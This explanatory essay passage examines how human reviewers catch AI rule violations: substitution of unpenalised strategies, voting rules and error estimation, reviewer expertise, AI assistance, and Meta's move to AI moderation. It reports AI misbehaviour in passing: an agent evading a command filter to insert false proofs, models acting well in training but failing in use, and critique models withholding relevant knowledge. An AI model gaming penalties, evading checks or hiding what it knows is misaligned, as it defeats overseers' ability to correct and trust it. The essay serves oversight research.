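Road Runner is an example of a more general problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks some action X highest. If its developers add a penalty for X, the next-best action may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this substitute may be just as dangerous.

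Suppose a health assistant gets 10 points for telling a user to take a partner's migraine tablets, 9.8 for remarking that plenty of people borrow one, and 7 for suggesting a call to a pharmacist. If only the direct advice to take the tablets is penalized, the remark becomes the highest-scoring answer. If reviewers start flagging the remark too, the assistant may hint at the same advice instead. Suggesting the pharmacist scores highest only when every answer that would otherwise get more than 7 points is penalized enough to fall below 7.

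AI agents can find such gaps without further training. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. An automatic filter banned four commands, but one agent got past it with a feature that wasn't on the list and saved this method for later use. False proofs entered a shared library, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

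The argument is most convincing when the rule is a list with gaps, since anything missing from the list carries no penalty. A classifier trained on examples may also penalise similar cases that nobody has labelled. Such a classifier stopped even an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone in Pong, but in Road Runner it stopped only the familiar way of dying and missed one that looked different. The extent of the problem therefore depends on how well the penalty generalises and how much the system gains from violations that remain unpenalised.

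### Can fresh labels keep pace?

One reply is that oversight doesn't have to anticipate every substitute, because reviewers can repeatedly label the system's latest outputs and the operator can retrain it each time. Saunders and colleagues propose several periods of human oversight for this reason, and Dai and colleagues used three rounds of labelling. If the system can do little damage between rounds, a new kind of violation is a temporary nuisance.

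Retraining a model on human vetoes works well when reviewers can recognise new violations. For example, any player can identify a lost life in Road Runner, however it happened. Retraining works much less well for errors like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people accepted between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Retraining the model on those verdicts would reward many of the errors the operator wanted to remove.

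Suppose 270 of 300 violations are visible and 30 are hidden. Each round of training removes 80% of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones. After three rounds, about two visible violations and all 30 hidden ones remain. The number of violations that the example reviewer flags falls from about 190 to three, a drop of 98%, while the true number falls by only 89%. The flags don't show that nearly all the remaining violations are hidden. This example assumes that training doesn't create any new hidden violations.

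Repeated review still removed 268 violations in this example, which is a gain if each one does modest damage. To learn about the other 32, the operator needs evidence from outside the reviewer pool, such as records of what happened after users followed the advice.

In a high-stakes setting, the operator may not get another round of training. Ziegler told Filan that even a perfect training signal could produce a system that behaves well throughout training and then fails in use. The system might misbehave only after a clear sign that training is over, or so rarely that it probably never would during training. In either case, reviewers could label every training output correctly and find nothing to veto.

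## Combining the flags of several reviewers

If each reviewer misses 30% of violations, an operator can have several reviewers check every output. Together they may miss far fewer, but only if they tend to miss different violations.

### How many flags should block an output

The operator needs a rule for turning several flags into one decision. It could block an output after a single flag, or only when a majority of reviewers flag it. Both are k-of-n rules, which block an output when at least k of the n reviewers flag it.

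Suppose five people check the usual 100,000 outputs, of which 300 are violations. Each performs like the example reviewer, who catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted outputs, and they make their errors independently. If each reviewer flags an output with probability p, then

P(exactly i of n flag it) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reviewers from n. Adding up these terms from i = k to i = n gives the chance that the rule blocks the output.

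All five reviewers miss a violation with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the any-flag rule catches 299 of the 300. But all five pass a permitted output only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the rule also blocks about 22,550 legitimate answers. For a majority, which means three or more flags, the sums are

violations: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

permitted outputs: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

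The majority therefore catches 251 violations and wrongly blocks about 115 permitted outputs.

| Rule | Violations caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 210 | 4,985 | 4% |
| 1 of 5 | 299 | about 22,550 | 1.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 291 | about 2,250 | 11% |
| 3 of 5 | 251 | about 115 | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 158 | about 3 | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 50 | almost none | over 99% |

The majority both misses fewer violations and raises fewer false flags than one reviewer, with a d′ of about 4.0 instead of 2.17.

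The best rule depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false flag. Blocking after two flags instead of three catches 40 more violations and adds about 2,140 false flags, or 54 for each extra violation caught. Blocking after one flag instead of two adds nearly 2,400 false flags for each extra violation caught. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, two flags is the best threshold.

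It also depends on how reluctant the reviewers are to flag. Suppose violations are so rare that reviewers have become hesitant, and each catches only 44% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted outputs. A majority of five then catches 39% of violations, fewer than one reviewer alone. When each person misses more than half of the violations, the majority usually misses them too. With a threshold of two flags, the same five would catch 73% of violations and raise about 98 false flags. A majority rule that did well on a balanced test could therefore do badly in real use, where violations are rare.

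Having five people read every output takes 500,000 judgements. If one person read all the outputs and the other four read only those the first had flagged, the total would fall to about 121,000. If three flags were still needed to block an output, this would catch 192 violations with about 70 false flags. The other four reviewers could remove the first reader's false flags, but they would never see the 90 violations that the first reader passed.

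Yes-or-no votes also discard some of what reviewers notice. If each reviewer could report exactly how much evidence they saw, and the operator averaged the reports, d′ would be 2.17 × √5, or 4.85. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the five would then catch about 289 violations with the same 115 false flags. Real confidence ratings are less exact, but in the study of cancerous blood cells, averaging nine people's corrected probabilities missed far fewer cells than pooling their yes-or-no answers.

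### When everyone misses the same violations

Now suppose that 60 of the 300 violations look so innocent that no reviewer flags them. Each reviewer catches 87.5% of the other 240, which is 210, or 70% of all 300. The individual scores are the same as before, but the combined results change.

| Rule | Caught if errors are independent | Caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 299 | 240 |
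| 2 of 5 | 291 | 240 |
| 3 of 5 | 251 | 236 |
| 4 of 5 | 158 | 211 |
| 5 of 5 | 50 | 123 |

No rule catches more than 240 violations, and a panel of 5,000 people wouldn't either. If reviewers each flagged 5% of the hidden violations by accident, the any-flag rule would block about 14 of the 60, but only because it blocks the same share of permitted outputs. The any-flag rule now catches only four more violations than the majority rule, and it still adds over 22,000 false flags. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold rises from two flags to three. An operator who assumes that errors are independent may therefore choose the wrong rule and overestimate how well it works.

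The blind spot makes the reviewers look more consistent. Two of them would both flag 184 of the violations, compared with 147 if their errors were independent. They would also miss the same violations much more often. A second reviewer would miss 71% of the violations that the first missed, compared with 30% if their errors were independent, and a fourth would miss 99% of those that the first three missed.

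Shared false alarms are a problem too. Suppose 5,000 of the permitted outputs look alarming, perhaps because they quote slurs to condemn them, and each reviewer flags half of these outputs. Even if each reviewer's overall false-flag rate stays at 5%, the majority would raise about 2,500 false flags instead of 115.

### The jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority votes. If every voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (for odd numbers) and approaches 1.

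A common modern version requires voters to be right more than half the time in each possible situation. For a veto, this means being right more than half the time on violations and also on permitted outputs. The example reviewer meets this requirement, with 70% accuracy on violations and 95% on permitted outputs. If reviewers' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 such reviewers would catch 285 of the 300 violations, and a majority vote of 25 would catch 295.

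Keeping votes secret does not make them independent in this sense. Secrecy stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their errors still coincide when something influences all of them. Its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a noisy or overheated room. Reviewers who work alone may read the same output, follow the same policy and have had the same training.

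Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as jurors are added, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors conclude that the person must have been there. Adding jurors helps correct individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not mistakes caused by evidence that would mislead even an ideal reader. In the blind-spot example, a fifth of violations look permitted to everyone, so the limit is 80%, or 240 violations.

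Dietrich and List also prove that, depending on the standard of proof, even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. With vetoes, the concern is a violation that every reviewer passes. An output that all five reviewers pass has about a 1 in 106,000 chance of being a violation if their errors are independent, and about a 1 in 1,300 chance with the blind spot.

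These problems are not a reason to prefer a single reviewer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Even with the blind spot, a majority vote of five reviewers catches 236 violations, compared with 210 for one reviewer, and raises far fewer false flags if the reviewers' false flags are independent.

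### Estimating errors without an answer key

Majority voting gives careful and careless reviewers equal weight. An operator would like to give accurate reviewers more weight, but identifying them requires the true labels, which the weighted votes are meant to estimate.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate both together. They developed the method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. The core of the procedure, as Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes it, is a pair of alternating calculations. For flags, it works like this:

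1. Start with a rough guess, such as treating the share of reviewers who flagged an output as the probability that it is a violation.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the base rate and each reviewer's catch rate and false-flag rate.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each output is a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each reviewer has a catch rate h and a false-flag rate f. Step 3 starts from the odds that any output is a violation, b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. It multiplies these odds by h / f for each reviewer who flagged the output and by (1 − h) / (1 − f) for each who passed it.

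Suppose the current estimate of the base rate is 10%. Reviewers A and B each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of permitted outputs, while C catches 50% and wrongly flags 20%. If only A flags an output, the odds are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.02) × (0.1 / 0.98) × (0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32

which is a probability of about 24%. If only C flags it, the probability is 0.3%. If A and B flag it and C doesn't, it is over 99%. A majority vote would treat the two lone flags identically.

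Step 2 then counts violations and false flags in fractions. If A flagged two outputs, with 24% and 99% probabilities of being violations, Step 2 counts 1.23 caught violations and 0.77 false flags for A.

The method can identify C as careless because C's flags rarely coincide with anyone else's. But it assumes that reviewers err independently once the true label is fixed, so it attributes any pattern of agreement to the true label. If every reviewer passes an output, the method treats that as strong evidence that the output is permitted. In the blind-spot example, it would estimate about 240 violations and a catch rate of 87.5%, when the correct figures are 300 and 70%.

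The method underrates a reviewer who recognises violations that the others miss. Suppose five people check 1,000 medical answers, of which 100 contain obvious violations, another 100 contain dangerous doses that only the one pharmacist in the group can recognise, and 800 are permitted. Everyone catches 90% of the obvious violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted answers, and the pharmacist also catches 90 of the dangerous doses. The method classes those doses as permitted because four of the five reviewers passed them. It therefore estimates the pharmacist's false-flag rate at about 12%, compared with 2% for the others, and gives the pharmacist's flags less weight. An operator who used these estimates to remove poor reviewers might remove the pharmacist, the best reviewer in the group.

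### Separating noise from disagreement between groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) drops the assumption that each item has only one true label. Its model sorts reviewers into known groups and gives each item a true label for each group. Each reviewer has their own probability of "spamming", which means answering from habit regardless of the item, and otherwise reports their group's label. The model estimates the group labels and the spamming rates together. If members of a group consistently give the same unusual answer, the model can treat it as that group's view rather than a series of mistakes.

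The researchers tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They divided 150 simulated reviewers into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the two groups disagreed about more items, methods that assume a single truth, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered the minority's labels less accurately. NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels, but the minority's less accurately. Its estimates of each reviewer's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar single-truth method called MACE. Ivey and colleagues warn that people using the older methods can mistake good reviewers for bad ones.

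Capturing a small group's views takes many labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to reach 92% accuracy on its views. When it made up 10%, reaching the same accuracy would have taken more than 15. If five reviewers are drawn at random, about 59% of items will have no reviewer from a group that makes up 10% of the pool.

On real data, sorting reviewers by age, gender, race and education improved a classifier's predictions of what each group found polite, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people's disagreements about offensiveness in this dataset weren't related to which group they belonged to.

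NUTMEG could help with the medical answers if the operator grouped reviewers by expertise and had enough pharmacists. Its output would then show that pharmacists consider an answer a violation and other reviewers don't. NUTMEG doesn't determine which group is right, so the operator must decide that before blocking anything. It also can't detect a violation that no group recognises, because the groups don't disagree about it.

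### How real panels perform

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, measured how quickly extra reviewers stop helping. For each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, they collected 20 judgements of whether it contained a personal attack. They took the majority verdict of ten randomly chosen people as the truth and used the judgements of between one and ten of the others to predict it. They scored the predictions by ROC AUC, which here is the chance that an attack drew a larger share of flags than a harmless comment did.

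| Reviewers making the prediction | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.955 |
| 5 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 0.985 |

Going from one reviewer to three raised the score by 0.07, while going from five to ten raised it by only 0.014. However, the reviewers were scored against the opinion of ten more people from the same pool. The scores show how many people it takes to reproduce a larger panel's verdict, and would be just as high if the whole pool shared a blind spot. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers may define a personal attack differently from Wikipedia's own community.

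They also found that classifiers trained on the share of reviewers who saw an attack did better than those trained on the majority verdict, even at predicting the majority verdict. An operator that stores only the final decision loses the vote shares.

The multilingual test by Zhao and colleagues compared reviewers' answers with the dataset's labels, which did not come from those reviewers. Individual answers matched the labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for the 260 AI responses close to the rule's boundary. Ten people judged each of those 260 responses, and their majority verdict matched the label 82.7% of the time, counting five-to-five ties as failures.

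Voting clearly helped, but less than the jury theorem would predict. If each reviewer had an independent 72.6% chance of being right on every response, a majority of ten would have been right about 89% of the time. On about 45 responses, the reviewers tied or sided against the label. Another reviewer could break a tie, but on responses that most people misjudge, a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

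The labels also came from a vote. Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of five AI models agreed on its label. AI models can all miss the same things too, and this procedure would have discarded many of the texts they disagreed on.

### When only one reviewer objects

If reviewers are equally able and err independently, a lone flag is nearly always a mistake. In the five-reviewer example, about 20,310 outputs receive exactly one flag, and only eight or nine of them are violations. That rate, about one in 2,400, is lower than the one in 333 among all outputs because four passes are stronger evidence against a violation than one flag is for it.

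In practice, a flag from only one reviewer can be much more valuable. In the Twitter study, 40% of the confirmed hateful tweets had a hate flag from only one of three reviewers.

A lone flag deserves the most attention when the reviewer who raised it knows something the others don't. If the 60 hidden violations all involved dangerous doses, and one of the five reviewers were a pharmacist who caught 87.5% of them, the pharmacist alone would flag about 52, and the majority rule would discard all of those flags. The pharmacist would also be the only reviewer to flag about 4,060 permitted outputs, so about one in 78 of the pharmacist's lone flags would be right. But if a twentieth of permitted outputs concerned medicines, and false flags were spread evenly across subjects, about one in five of the pharmacist's lone flags on medicines would be right.

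These flags are too unreliable to justify blocking an output, but useful enough to justify a second review. The operator could block outputs with three or more flags and send those with two to a slower check. In the example with independent errors, the slower check would receive about 2,180 outputs, including 40 violations. Sending every output with a single flag as well would add a fifth of all traffic to find eight or nine more violations. It makes more sense to send single-flag outputs only when the flag comes from a reviewer with relevant knowledge or falls under a rule where one miss could be disastrous.

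The second reviewer needs something the first group lacked, such as more time, more context or the dissenter's reasons. Otherwise the check only adds another vote, and the pharmacist is outvoted five to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how discussion lets people share the sources behind their judgements but also makes those judgements less independent. Reviewers should therefore record their flags before they discuss a case. The pharmacist can then explain why the dose is dangerous, and the operator still has a record of who noticed the danger unprompted.

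Software can also help choose cases for review. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes a model trained to predict how much people would disagree about a comment. Moderators set the level of predicted disagreement at which a comment goes to a person. This makes good use of reviewers' time on contested cases, but if a violation looks harmless to everyone, the model would predict agreement and the violation might never reach a second reviewer.

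To find such violations, the operator has to recheck some outputs that nobody flagged. Random selection is inefficient because there are only 60 hidden violations among about 77,200 unanimous passes, so a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. But if a twentieth of the permitted outputs concern medicines, a pharmacist who checked 1,000 unanimous passes on that subject would see about 15.

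## Choosing, training and assisting reviewers

Adding reviewers with the same gaps in knowledge doesn't help catch violations that all the current reviewers miss, but adding someone with the relevant expertise, such as a pharmacist, might. An operator can recruit people with the missing knowledge, train its current reviewers, or give them software that flags what they would otherwise overlook.

### Known-answer tests

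Operators often screen reviewers by testing them on items with known answers and keeping those who score well, but a short test is unreliable. Suppose reviewers must catch at least 80% of the planted violations to pass. If the test contains ten violations, a reviewer who normally catches 90% of violations passes 93% of the time, but one who normally catches 70% still passes 38% of the time. With 50 violations, the pass rates are 99% and 8%.

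A longer test still selects people who agree with whoever wrote the answer key. Suppose a company tests reviewers on 40 medical answers, 20 of them obvious violations and 20 marked as permitted. Six of the "permitted" answers recommend dangerous doses, which the test writer didn't notice. A pharmacist flags 18 of the obvious violations and all six dangerous answers, and scores 80%. A colleague who flags the same 18 and nothing else scores 95%. If the pass mark is 85%, the company turns the pharmacist away. The company could find the errors in its key by checking which items good candidates get "wrong", since several pharmacists would fail on the same six.

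Researchers can also get a trustworthy answer by creating the fault deliberately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and wrote down what each one did. The researchers therefore knew about those bugs whether or not anyone else noticed them.

### Experts and members of protected groups

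Expertise can reduce over-flagging as well as under-flagging. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared how crowd workers and feminist and anti-racism activists labelled tweets for racism and sexism. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better.

However, the more recent studies of chatbot answers and AI-written reports showed that specialists can miss many errors in their own fields. The OpenAI study helps to explain why. Its reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it, yet AI models caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular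 Python libraries. An operator that hires Python experts may therefore get reviewers who know little about the library used in the code they review.

For rules against demeaning people, the relevant knowledge may come from having been a target. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave the same comments to three pools of American reviewers: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups, and the pools differed significantly in which ones they called toxic. A reviewer who flags a coded insult because they have heard it before has relevant knowledge, like the pharmacist. But the operator still has to decide which pool to follow when the pools disagree.

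### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision an explicit setting. The operator specifies who should fill the seats of a jury, usually 12, and a model predicts how they would vote, so the operator doesn't have to convene a real jury.

The model was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. It predicts how every reviewer would rate a new comment, based on the comment, the groups the reviewer belongs to and the reviewer's past ratings. It then draws many juries that fit the operator's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

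Jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using information about individuals. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black reviewers, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65.

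The operator can also check how much the jury would have to change to reverse a decision. Suppose eight jurors come from a group whose predicted rating is 0.7 and four from a group whose predicted rating is 1.4, and a comment counts as toxic if the average exceeds 1. The average is 0.93, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to 0.99, and moving another raises it to 1.05, which reverses the decision.

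To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed the choices of 16. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the pool of people who produced the original labels. Using the juries instead of the standard classifier changed 14% of decisions. The experiment had no independent way to tell whether the new decisions were better, but a company's selection of reviewers affects many of its vetoes even when that selection isn't deliberate.

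Jury learning is better suited to deciding what a policy should prohibit than to finding violations of it. It learned from people's opinions about toxicity, and its predicted jurors cannot be used to discover new kinds of problems. If pharmacists had never labelled an answer about a certain drug interaction, the model would have little basis for predicting that they would object to one. The operator can give particular groups more seats on the jury for certain subjects, such as women for comments about misogyny, but software must first recognise the subject.

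### What training gains

Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can greatly improve agreement. Evidence that training helps reviewers catch more violations is harder to find, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published some indirectly.

Meta estimates how common violations are by having people label samples of content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. It gave largely the same explanation for earlier rises in several categories in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

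The published figures fit two explanations. If the content stayed the same and the new labels are right, the reviewers had been missing about a third of these violations. If the new labels are too strict, the reviewers have started to flag permitted posts.

Errors of this size also distort estimates of how well moderation works. If reviewers missed a third of the violations in the sample, a platform that appears to have caught 60% of all violations really caught 40%.

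### AI that points things out

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways for language models to help Google's reviewers. The tests used 40,000 comments that reviewers had judged to violate policies on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism or election misinformation, and 10,000 that reviewers had passed. The best version of the system used PaLM 2, a Google model long since replaced by newer ones, and matched the reviewers' verdicts 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the policy.

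Half of the comments in each test were violations, which made the model's flags look more precise than they would be in use. For hate speech, it flagged 94.8% of violations and 12.7% of permitted comments, so 88% of its flags were right. At the same rates, only about 45% of its flags would be right in a queue where one item in ten is a violation. It also did worse on longer comments. Putting all four policies into one set of instructions lowered its accuracy by up to 13.7 percentage points, with the largest drop for the policy that came last.

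The researchers then tried the model on a live queue of user-reported posts. For two weeks, it highlighted words that might break a policy, and reviewers made the decisions. Compared with the previous two weeks, the same reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in the time taken. A nine-point rise in recall would cut the example reviewer's misses from 90 to 63. Lowering the criterion would normally raise recall but lower precision, so the highlights probably improved discrimination. However, the reviewers had volunteered, all the content was in English, and the posts or the reviewers' habits may have changed between the two periods.

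A critique, unlike a highlight, explains what is wrong. This helps because checking a claimed flaw is often easier than finding one. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game. A reviewer who had missed the error could confirm it by glancing back at the story, which mentions Minecraft.

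When Saunders and colleagues gave reviewers critiques written by a model, the reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. But the researchers found signs that models can leave relevant knowledge about a flaw out of their critiques, so an assistant that raises no objection may still have information the reviewer needs.

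McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code by training a version of GPT-4 on bugs that people had inserted. The model caught more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code, although it had been trained to criticise code.

The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. Filtering the AI's suggestions in this way reduces false flags but does little about violations the AI missed.

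Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of long AI-written reports was more encouraging. Evidence from AI fact-checkers made the specialists much more accurate, and over several rounds of checking, people and software corrected each other's mistakes.

#### Following bad advice

Wrong assistance can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, but it still dropped from about 82% to 46%.

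If an assistant points out a share a of violations, and reviewers catch a share h₁ of those and h₀ of the rest, then

overall catch rate = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

Suppose the assistant points out 90% of violations. Reviewers catch 90% of these, but they have come to rely on the assistant and catch only 40% of the others. Overall they catch 85%, up from the 70% that the example reviewer catches alone. If a newer AI system then produces subtler violations and the assistant points out only half of them, the catch rate drops to 65%, and the reviewers would do better without help.

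An average improvement, like the one in Google's pilot, can therefore hide a decline in how often reviewers catch violations that the assistant misses. To detect that decline, an operator would have to plant violations that the assistant doesn't point out and compare how often assisted and unassisted reviewers catch them.

### The dispute over replacing reviewers

Meta is using AI to replace some human reviews as well as to assist reviewers. In March 2026, it announced that it would use newer AI systems for much more of its moderation and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, language models were doing about half of the reviews that people used to do, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

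Some of the company's examples suggest that AI can fill gaps that extra reviewers wouldn't. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another stopped an account takeover after a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer on its own. A third caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It is unclear from the published comparison whether the AI and the review teams checked the same posts. If they did, the teams must have missed at least half of the violations. But the AI may have found more only because it checked more posts, not because it was better at recognising violations.

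Meta's broadest comparison is more modest. In November 2026, it told the Guardian that its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the newspaper the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some of the remaining human teams have only half their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can appeal.

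In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people would make the final decision when users appeal against losing an account. Four months later, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that users could often appeal only through more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach the final stage.

#### What 13% and 10% could mean

Both percentages are relative, and Meta's statement doesn't include the starting rates. If people catch 70% of violations, finding 10% more raises the catch rate to 77% and removes nearly a quarter of the misses. If they catch 30%, it raises the rate to 33% and removes about 4% of the misses. In 2025, Meta estimated that about one in ten removals by its existing mix of people and software was wrong. If "mistakes" means wrong removals and people alone had that error rate, 13% fewer mistakes would lower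 the number from 10 to 8.7 in every hundred removals.

An average can also improve while some users get much worse decisions. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language, and nine in ten decisions concern posts in English. If AI is wrong 8% of the time in English but 15% of the time in all other languages, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. So Meta's figure and its employees' complaints can both be true. The company emphasises that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but they may still make many mistakes in some of those languages.

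#### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Before Meta deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a known-answer test, and it has the same limit as the one the pharmacist failed. If the experienced reviewers overlook a kind of insult, the test counts an AI as correct when it overlooks that insult too and as mistaken when it catches it.

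Google's study gives an idea of how much the choice of judge can matter. On hate speech, the model and the reviewers disagreed about 8.9% of the comments, and the study counted every disagreement as the model's mistake. When the researchers rechecked 100 of these comments, they judged the reviewers wrong on 49 and the model wrong on 43, and couldn't decide the other eight without more context. On violent extremism, they judged the model wrong more often than the reviewers, by 50 to 34.

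The researchers may not have been better judges than the reviewers. They weren't trained policy reviewers and, unlike the reviewers, couldn't see the surrounding conversation. They also rechecked only disagreements, so the hundred cases couldn't include a violation that both the model and the reviewers had missed.

Such shared mistakes are likely at Meta, because its models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta is also starting to use AI to help estimate how common violations are. If similar models remove violations and count those that remain, a shared blind spot will lower both the number removed and the number counted, and the published figures will look better than they should.

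Meta's critics have no better measurements. Employees and banned users see individual failures, and probably hear more about bad decisions than good ones. An outside body with access to the data could settle part of the argument. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has called for independent oversight of the change and for performance data. The Board has early, confidential access to the new system and is preparing guidance for the industry (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). To find out who is right, it would need a sample of decisions in each language, labelled by people who understand the language and don't know whether a person or an AI made each decision.

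### When AI chooses what people see

An operator that keeps human reviewers may still use AI to decide what reaches them. Google tested this on 2,700 posts from the live queue, where about a tenth of posts typically violate a policy. The model could have removed 41.5% of the queue while still sending reviewers 95.1% of the violations. That would have spared reviewers about 1,120 posts, roughly 13 of them violations.

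Suppose a filter performed equally well on the usual 100,000 outputs with 300 violations. It would send the example reviewer about 285 of the violations, and the reviewer would catch 200, compared with 210 without the filter. But the filter would free 41,500 judgements, enough for a second reviewer to check about 71% of the remaining outputs. If the two reviewers' errors are independent and either can veto an output, they would catch about 242 violations, so on these numbers the filter is well worth having. They might not raise more false flags than one reviewer would without the filter, because it has already removed many permitted outputs, although the ones that remain are probably harder to judge.

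However, it does limit what people can achieve. Better training, a more suitable jury or five reviewers instead of two could bring the total closer to 285 but never above it. The limit is much lower if people review only a small share of the outputs. With the Twitter classifiers, for example, the 3.2% of tweets rated most suspicious contained only half of the hate speech.

The ceiling can also fall unnoticed once a filter is in use, because nobody reads the outputs it discards unless the operator keeps sending a random sample of them to reviewers. Google could count the violations its model missed because people reviewed every post in the test, including those the filter would have removed. Even in the test, a "violation" meant a post that people had flagged, so the 95.1% leaves out anything that both the model and the reviewers missed.

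If the AI system under review is also trained on the flags, violations that the filter hides receive no penalty, and training may make them more common. Reviewers could still catch 70% of the violations they see while a growing share never reaches them.
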